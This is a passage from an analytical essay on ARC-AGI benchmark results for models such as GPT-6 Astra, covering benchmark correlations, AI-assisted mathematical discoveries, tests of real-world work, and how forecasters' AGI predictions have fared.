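| Artificial Analysis' coding index | 65 | 67 |
| Epoch AI's general index | 162 | 166 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% |

Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was eight times Sol's, but the other scores rose slightly or not at all. The two models tied on the general index because Astra's gains on some tests offset its losses on others. Astra gained six points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and its hallucination rate on another test fell from 92% to 51%. But it lost about 80 points on GDPval-AA, which covers work tasks from 44 occupations and uses a chess-style rating system. With that gap, Astra's work would lose to Sol's in about 61% of comparisons.

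The tie depended on which tests were in the index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists the nine tests used at launch, none of which was a version of ARC-AGI. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test that models had nearly mastered, added two tests of realistic office work and gave more weight to private questions. Later that month, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) placed GPT-6.1 Sol five points above GPT-5.6 Sol and one point below Astra, so Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by about six points on the revised index.

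Astra improved outside ARC too, but less dramatically. The scales aren't comparable, though, and a moderate improvement may produce a large jump in score on ARC-AGI-3. Leading models play efficiently once they understand a game, so a model that gets slightly better at understanding games may go from failing many of them to winning them.

Later results fit this explanation. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on its index and GPT-6.2 Astra second, and Fable 5.2 also beat GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness. Models have also improved at games outside ARC. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. But people have written a lot about that game online, so it is a weaker test of learning something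 unfamiliar.

### How ARC scores correlate with other scores

Researchers can also compare many models and check whether those that do well on one test do well on others. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that one doesn't help predict the other. Scores on most AI tests correlate positively. In one study that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews, the average correlation between tests was 0.56.

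Some of this agreement arises because newer models beat older ones at almost everything, just as children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both grow with age. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, therefore grouped models by release date and looked at four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. A single factor accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models from the period when reasoning models appeared. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but a fall would make sense if training in reasoning helped with mathematics more than with recalling facts. A gain on one test would then be less reliable for predicting gains on the others.

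Krakauer's tests didn't include ARC-AGI, and the studies that include it are very small. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gave models a picture version of Raven's matrices, a human intelligence test that involves picking the missing piece of a pattern. Scores correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2 but at only 0.09 with the average of 11 general benchmarks. This suggests that ARC measures a skill with visual patterns that most tests miss. However, the ARC correlation was calculated from six models, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99.

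*Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.65 between the rankings of models on ARC-AGI and on a test of understanding humour. The correlation rose to 0.94 when the researchers excluded OpenAI's o-series models, because those ARC scores came from versions trained on ARC tasks. The statistics imply that about six models remained, and that the two rankings differed only in the order of two adjacent models. The higher correlation is what one would expect if training on ARC tasks raised ARC scores more than it improved general reasoning, but so few models are not enough to establish that.

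Models that scored above 90% on many knowledge tests still scored below 20% on ARC-AGI-2. Vahdati and colleagues therefore described broad knowledge and fluid reasoning as "orthogonal", or independent, but the gap shows only that ARC-AGI-2 was harder for those models. Two tests can differ greatly in difficulty and still rank models in the same order. The best models have since passed 95% on ARC-AGI-2.

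None of these studies covers ARC-AGI-3. They give some reason to think that ARC scores reflect a real ability, but they are too small to show how much improvement on other tasks to expect from a given gain on ARC.

### Easy questions that models still get wrong

A high average can also hide failures on simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

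The questions in Humanity's First Exam come in groups of four, an original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and related variants. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

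Small error rates explain much of this drop, since a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right has only an 89% chance of getting four right in a row. The top five models solved every group when Kelly and colleagues counted the best of several tries, so the models had the necessary abilities but didn't use them reliably. The questions are also harder for models than a random sample of easy questions would be, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it.

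Astra's near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score is consistent with these failures. In a game, a wrong move changes the screen, so the player can notice the mistake and try something else, which takes a few extra actions. An exam question gives no such feedback, and someone who asks a model to read a figure from a chart may not notice a mistake.

Models usually receive ARC grids as text, so a high ARC score is little evidence of how well a model sees. In Kelly and colleagues' study, mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with these mistakes than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses in models' vision.

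### New mathematics

Open mathematical problems test invention more directly, because a model can't find the answer in its training data if nobody knows it yet. One such problem was the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It concerns functions that take several numbers and return several numbers, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example:

```
f(x, y) = (x + y^2, y)        undone by        g(u, v) = (u - v^2, v)
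```

The Jacobian determinant, a quantity from calculus, shows whether a function can be undone near a given point. For f it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another function of the same kind undoes the whole function, as g does here.

By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false for three or more variables. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is very quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. To verify it, a mathematician calculates the determinant and confirms that two different inputs give the same output, which means that nothing can undo the function. There are so many possible functions that something must have guided the search towards promising ones.

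On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, which adds up to about 100 years of agent time.

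The credit is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced its model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with heavy use of AI, that infinite speeds can arise without any outside force.

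The dispute matters because the central method may have been the most inventive part of the proof. If it came from Buckmaster and Alpöge, OpenAI's agents showed that they could carry out an enormous technical project, but not that they could invent the method behind it. The Jacobian counterexample is therefore simpler evidence of AI finding something new, although Fable's users also chose the problem and may have guided the search.

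Neither result is strong evidence about ARC scores. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that a more capable internal model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, while Astra helped put it into a form a computer could check. Models were also good at research mathematics before they were good at the ARC-AGI-3 games. Howlett's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reports that the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems in June 2026. The best official ARC-AGI-3 score at that time was 1.5%.

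### Whether mathematics is a special case

People who expect scaling to succeed can read these results as evidence that known methods, given enough computation, produce new ideas. The number of agents used in the Navier–Stokes work supports this reading. But outsiders don't know how OpenAI trained the internal model, so it may depend on a new training method. The results show that AI can make discoveries, but they don't show that scaling alone was enough.

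Sceptics reply that mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check a proof. Suppose 10,000 agents work independently, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a valid proof. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%, and a checking program can pick out the valid proof. If the agents were writing business strategies, a company would have 10,000 documents and no quick way to find the best one. Checkable answers also make reinforcement learning easier.

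In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, 吴 (2026) applies this argument to Astra's test scores. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, whose tasks resemble office procedures, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks. 吴 concludes that Astra does well when rules are clear and answers can be verified, but often fails when a process is long and its goal is vague.

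The scores fit that explanation but don't establish it. Whether 41% is a good score depends on how people do on the same test. Being able to check an answer helps, but it doesn't guarantee success. Astra scored only 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents carry out tasks on a computer and a program checks the results.

ARC-AGI-3, like mathematics, has a clear measure of success, since the game shows when a player has finished a level. Progress on the games and on proofs may therefore have the same cause. If so, neither would be strong evidence about how well AI can do work without such a measure.

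### Learning on the job

Critics of current systems also argue that models lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after training ends. An employee who learns that a client hates pie charts will still know it months later, but a model's weights are fixed, so it retains the preference only if the software around it saves a note and supplies it later.

ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability only over short periods. In the Standard harness, a model chooses which notes to keep, but they last for only one game. Astra clearly learned from one level to the next, but the games don't show whether it could build on its experience over several months.

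AA-Briefcase tests models on office projects that would take people several weeks, each with many linked tasks and thousands of files. Astra scored about 80 rating points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on it. This is some evidence that a model can make up for fixed weights by reading a long written record. But the test supplies the files, so the model doesn't have to decide what to remember as the weeks go by.

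Other results suggest that models still can't replace an experienced employee. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models 11 tasks from Epoch AI's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 65%. The newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra took the test in November, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met the standard.

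EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents had to follow an organisation's rules through a simulated nine-hour day while their responsibilities changed. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of these days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%.

It isn't clear that a lack of continual learning caused these failures. An Epoch employee knows from experience what colleagues expect, while a model has to work it out from the material it receives. But models also fail at one-off jobs, where experience with a particular client matters less. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a freelance project at least as well as a paid professional did. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose from 2.5% at the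 index's release to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. Agents that fail more than four fifths of such projects must have other weaknesses.

The same results show that models can do some useful work without being good at the ARC games. GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the freelance projects, although it scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3.

These tests show that the best models still fall short at realistic work and that the gap is shrinking. None of them gives a model the same job for months and records whether it makes fewer mistakes, so they can't show whether models could close the gap by keeping better notes or would need a way to update their weights as they work.

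### Other proposed tests of general intelligence

After Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, a research organisation that runs a conference and a journal on AGI, pointed out that neither had named a definition or a test. Both men lead companies that benefit from the claim. The society's report compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

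AGI Society found no generally accepted test for AGI and many gaps in the evidence. It could cite only results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain from the way they built it. Other proposed tests require much more than a language model normally does. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested the coffee test, in which a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed testing whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do.

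Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage suggested ten very different tasks and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. With any single benchmark, including ARC-AGI-3, a developer may succeed by preparing for one kind of problem. Using ten different tasks makes this harder but doesn't remove the risk, because developers can prepare for ten published tasks too.

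Nobody has run these tests on Astra, so the missing results don't show that it would fail them. OpenAI's charter offers a more practical standard, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company built a benchmark, GDPval, to measure performance on such work, but it reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). The closest independent evidence comes from GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' adapted version, on which Astra did worse than the model it replaced.

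## What each side predicted and how it has read the results

Both sides have interpreted each jump in ARC-AGI scores as support for their own position. That is easy to do once a score is out, so the predictions they made beforehand are a better test of each view.

| Who and when | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| François Chollet, June 2024 | A language model was unlikely to come close to solving ARC-AGI-1 within a year | OpenAI's o3 preview scored 87.5% six months later |
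| Ryan Greenblatt, June 2024 | Scale would solve ARC, as it solves other benchmarks | Scores rose after a change in training, then mostly with scale |
| Chollet, December 2024 | o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 | The released o3 scored 3% |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI would write 90% of code within three to six months | About 40% by September 2025 |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | Longer reasoning would not rescue language models | Reasoning models came close to the maximum on all three ARC tests |
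| Chollet, February 2026 | A leading model would nearly solve ARC-AGI-3 in about a year | GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in about seven months, in one of the two official setups |
| ARC Prize, before March 2026 | AI would need more actions than people even in games it could finish | Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels |

### Chollet's forecasts

In 2024, Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet why the best language model wouldn't nearly solve ARC within a year. Chollet doubted that methods driven by scaling would manage it, according to *On the Dwarkesh Chollet Podcast*, a commentary on their interview. He later credited o3 with an ability that earlier language models lacked, so he could say that it wasn't the kind of model he had doubted. But OpenAI's researchers described o3 as a language model with more reinforcement learning, and by that description his forecast was wrong.

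In the same interview, Chollet said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Afifi-Sabet (2026) quoted the remark in October in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* and read it as criticism of the industry's overindulgence in language models.

Chollet's claim that OpenAI delayed AGI by five to ten years can't be tested directly, but his later forecasts make it hard to believe. In 2025 he cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five, and in March 2026 he expected it in the early 2030s. If AGI arrives in 2031, it could have arrived between 2021 and 2026 without the delay. Some other approach would then have had to be close to AGI already, but no approach without a pretrained language model has matched the leading models on Chollet's tests.

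His forecast about o3 and ARC-AGI-2 was right, and the model did even worse than he expected, although ARC Prize tested a different version of o3 from the one he had seen. He also expected a smart person to score over 95% without training. In ARC Prize's study, people succeeded in only 62% of their attempts, but ARC Prize hadn't selected them for ability.

In February 2026, Chollet wrote that scores on ARC-AGI-3 would rise fast if large companies targeted the test directly, "like they did for ARC-2". After Astra's launch, he said that progress had been about twice as fast as he had expected. Readers quoted both posts on Hacker News, where one reader doubted that the difference between six months and a year meant much.

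Chollet may have conceded too much. His February post was about how models did with a minimal harness, and the best score in the Standard harness was 79% by early December. On that reading, his year isn't over and the test isn't solved. But he took Astra's result as a reason to bring his AGI forecast forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

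That revision was consistent with the view Semafor reported in April, when he said any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would represent real progress towards AGI. In 2024 he had said that the meaning of a high score would depend on how the model achieved it. The April statement made it harder for him to dismiss a quick rise in scores, and he accepted the rise when it came.

ARC Prize's failed prediction about actions is more informative than any of these dates because it followed from the founders' theory. If models are poor at learning from little experience, they should need more actions than people to work out a new game. ARC Prize says brute-force systems still do, but leading models no longer do. Practice on similar games could have helped Astra beat the human baseline, but the founders had not expected a model to beat it by any means.

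Mike Knoop argued in March 2026 that ARC scores reveal abilities before they become commercially useful, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). He expected progress on the games to signal that agents could work in unfamiliar, open-ended fields. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the games but fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. The useful ability may still be coming, or the games may not predict it.

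### Forecasts from people who expect scaling to succeed

Amodei's forecast about code was wrong by a wide margin. Six months after he made it, Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. He blamed the models of the time, and also said Amodei did not account for how slowly people adopt new tools. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so Amodei was right about the direction, but he had predicted a date by which AI would write all code.

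AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions. By 4 September it had graded five and counted one as correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Besides Amodei's, the misses include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably less accurate than average. Several also concern jobs, where outcomes depend as much on adoption as on AI's ability.

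Amodei's dates for AGI have slipped too. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* pointed out that Amodei told Patel in 2023 to expect something like AGI in two to three years, and was still giving the same estimate 20 months later. In June 2026 he thought another year or two of scaling would probably be enough.

The middle of Amodei's range has therefore moved 22 months later over 34 months, from about February 2026 to about December 2027. His forecasts have been too early, but the wait he predicts has shortened by about a year, although he did not describe exactly the same system each time. Chollet's forecasts have moved earlier, from the mid-2030s towards the present, so the two men now disagree by much less than they did in 2024.

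Other forecasters have changed their minds within months. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034, according to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026). By November he gave a better than even chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029.

Google DeepMind's founders also expect AGI soon. In October, Demis Hassabis was moving his forecast closer and expected AGI within two to three years, Kanchwala reported. His co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50% in November, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg means a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can, which is a lower bar than Hassabis's definition of a system with every cognitive ability of the human mind. Legg has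 favoured a date around 2028 since at least 2011, before anyone had trained a large language model.

### Reactions to Astra

Hassabis and Legg do not think AGI has arrived, but Greg Brockman, who spoke of "the AGI era", does. "For me personally, I do think we're there", he said, as AGI Society records. When Jensen Huang agreed on 6 September that AGI had arrived, Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. TNW quoted Knoop as saying that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

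*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* recounts that the economist Tyler Cowen called o3 AGI in April 2025. That same month, ARC Prize reported that o3 had scored no higher than 3% on its new test, ARC-AGI-2.

That low score later misled people in the other direction. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argued that AGI was a long way off, partly because models did poorly on ARC-AGI-2. Its forecast is still open, but the best models have since passed 95% on the test. The essay allowed for this, describing ARC-AGI-2 as a low bar that the test's designers hoped AI would clear within a few years.

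Marcus found Astra impressive and felt vindicated by its symbolic world models, but thought the key unknown was how robust those models are. He also predicted that Astra would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and perform best in fields where a program can check the answer. Its results on office work and mathematics have broadly fitted that prediction.

Marcus's claim of vindication is weaker. He wanted developers to build symbols and rules into their systems, while Astra may have learned to write in symbols through ordinary training. He can't know which happened, since he complained in the same post that outsiders don't know how Astra works. He had also been pessimistic about the method behind such models. In his 2025 article *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he used an Apple study of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi to argue against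 the hope that reasoning would put language models back on track.

Astra's notes fit an older argument from the scaling side at least as well. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Scott Alexander replied to Marcus that people don't have a separate world-modelling part either, only messy patterns of thought that, at their best, come close to a formal model. If Alexander is right, a network could come just as close through gradual improvement, without anyone adding a separate part.

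### Whether the sceptics keep moving the target

Forrester accuses Marcus of changing his standard for AGI. It points out that he had helped develop a definition of AGI, but after Astra he turned to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, some of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

The dates don't support the accusation, because Marcus and Brundage published their list on 30 December 2024, before both Astra and that definition. One task on the list is to master the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours. ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to this, although its games are much smaller than commercial ones.

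Forrester is right that the bar is high. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem judges that four of the tasks suit ordinary adults, two need experts, and four would stretch the most capable people alive, such as writing a Pulitzer-calibre book. A system that could do everything an ordinary adult or an expert can do would complete six. To reach the required eight, it would also have to complete two of the four hardest tasks.

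ARC Prize faces a similar accusation because it replaces each test that AI beats. In March 2026 a poster in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* predicted that language models would score high on ARC-AGI-3, enthusiasts would announce that AGI was seconds away, and cynics would scoff. The poster expected Chollet to then say that companies had gamed the test, and release ARC-AGI-4. The first half of the prediction came true, but Chollet treated the result as real progress.

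ARC Prize also began each replacement before AI had beaten the test it would replace. It started work on the second version in 2022, when the best systems solved well under half of the first. It had started on the third by December 2024, before releasing the second. By March 2026 it had begun a fourth and planned a fifth, although no leading model had reached 1% on the third. Knoop intended to release them about once a year if progress warranted it.

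So ARC Prize did not make up the replacements as excuses after a defeat. But if a new test is always on the way, no score on any one test can show that AI has reached AGI, and the founders need some other way to say when it has.

Chollet gave a criterion for AGI in December 2024, when ARC Prize wrote that AGI is here once creating tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI "becomes simply impossible". The founders have kept to this criterion. In 2025, The Decoder quoted them as saying that "as long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI", and in March 2026 Knoop said that the field could declare AGI once ARC Prize ran out of gaps to test.

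Under this criterion, beating a test counts as progress even if another follows, because each new gap should be harder to find and quicker to close. The record so far fits this. AI took about five years to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1, about 15 months on ARC-AGI-2 and a little over five months on ARC-AGI-3, if one accepts the score with the Provider Adapter. But companies also spent far more on AI in the later periods, so the gaps may have closed faster without being smaller.

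The criterion is still hard to apply. "Easy for regular people" could mean that most people succeed, but ARC Prize accepted games that only two of about ten people had finished. "Hard for AI" is equally vague. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models got nearly every easy question right on a single try but did worse when they had to be right consistently, so whether the gap has closed depends on whether consistency is required.

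It could also lead to a strange conclusion. If a system outperformed people at every job but failed on some peculiar visual puzzle that a child can solve, Chollet would have to deny that it was AGI, although people also fail at tasks that are easy for machines.

The fourth test could depart further from the criterion if it covers recursive self-improvement or open-ended innovation, as ARC Prize is considering. Hardly anyone can build a better AI system, so a model that failed to do so would not be failing at something easy for regular people. A test of innovation could avoid this problem by asking for something most people can invent, such as a new children's game. If ARC Prize instead chose tasks that only specialists can do and cited low scores as evidence against AGI, its critics could fairly say that it had changed its criterion.

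### Whether either claim could be proved wrong

Critics also object that whatever causes a success, Chollet and Knoop can call it a new idea. ARC Prize's reading of o3 gives this objection some support. It credited o3's success to architecture, which had probably changed little. Chollet also thought that systems like o3 relied on reasoning written by people, but a month later DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed that this was unnecessary. Although ARC Prize got these two important details wrong, it kept saying that progress needed new ideas.

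The claim that AI needs new ideas can't be disproved in its broadest form, because developers always change something when they train a larger model, and a determined sceptic can always credit any improvement to a new idea. The claim becomes testable when sceptics name the method they expect to fall short. Chollet did this when he claimed that larger pretrained models would not solve ARC-AGI-1, and that claim held up. His judgement in January 2026 that efficiency still needed new ideas was riskier, and it now looks doubtful because the price of a good score on the grid tasks fell so quickly.

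People who expect scaling to succeed can stretch their claim just as far, since Amodei's list of inputs can include any new training goal that works. One reader in the Hacker News discussion dismissed the need for new ideas and said that "ten times the params, ten times the test time compute" is usually enough to solve an ARC test. That claim is specific enough to be proved wrong, and GPT-4.5's low score on ARC-AGI-1 showed that the part about parameters was wrong for that test.

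A report about Astra's design shows how both sides could claim the same result. According to *Astra* (Reece, 2026), The Information reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its data through the same block of layers several times. For example, a model that runs through 20 layers three times does about as much computation per token as an ordinary 60-layer model, but stores about a third as many weights. The Tiny Recursive Model reuses one small network in a similar way.

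Brockman declined to discuss Astra's architecture, so outsiders can't confirm the report. If it is accurate, Knoop and Amodei could agree on how Astra works and still disagree about whether looping counts as a new idea. Knoop could say that Astra needed a change of architecture, the deepest grade of new idea. Amodei could answer that looping is a way to use more computation on each token, and that researchers had tried it years earlier in small models.

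The programmer George Hotz gave up his forecast in *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (geohot, 2026). He had expected "this set of tricks" to reach its limit in the first half of the year, because models learn from mediocre data. In November he called that view "dumb", after new models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each outdone him at some kind of programming. He now expects companies to keep improving the exercises they use for reinforcement learning. But if The Information is right about Astra, at least one company had changed its methods in the meantime, so Hotz may have conceded too soon.
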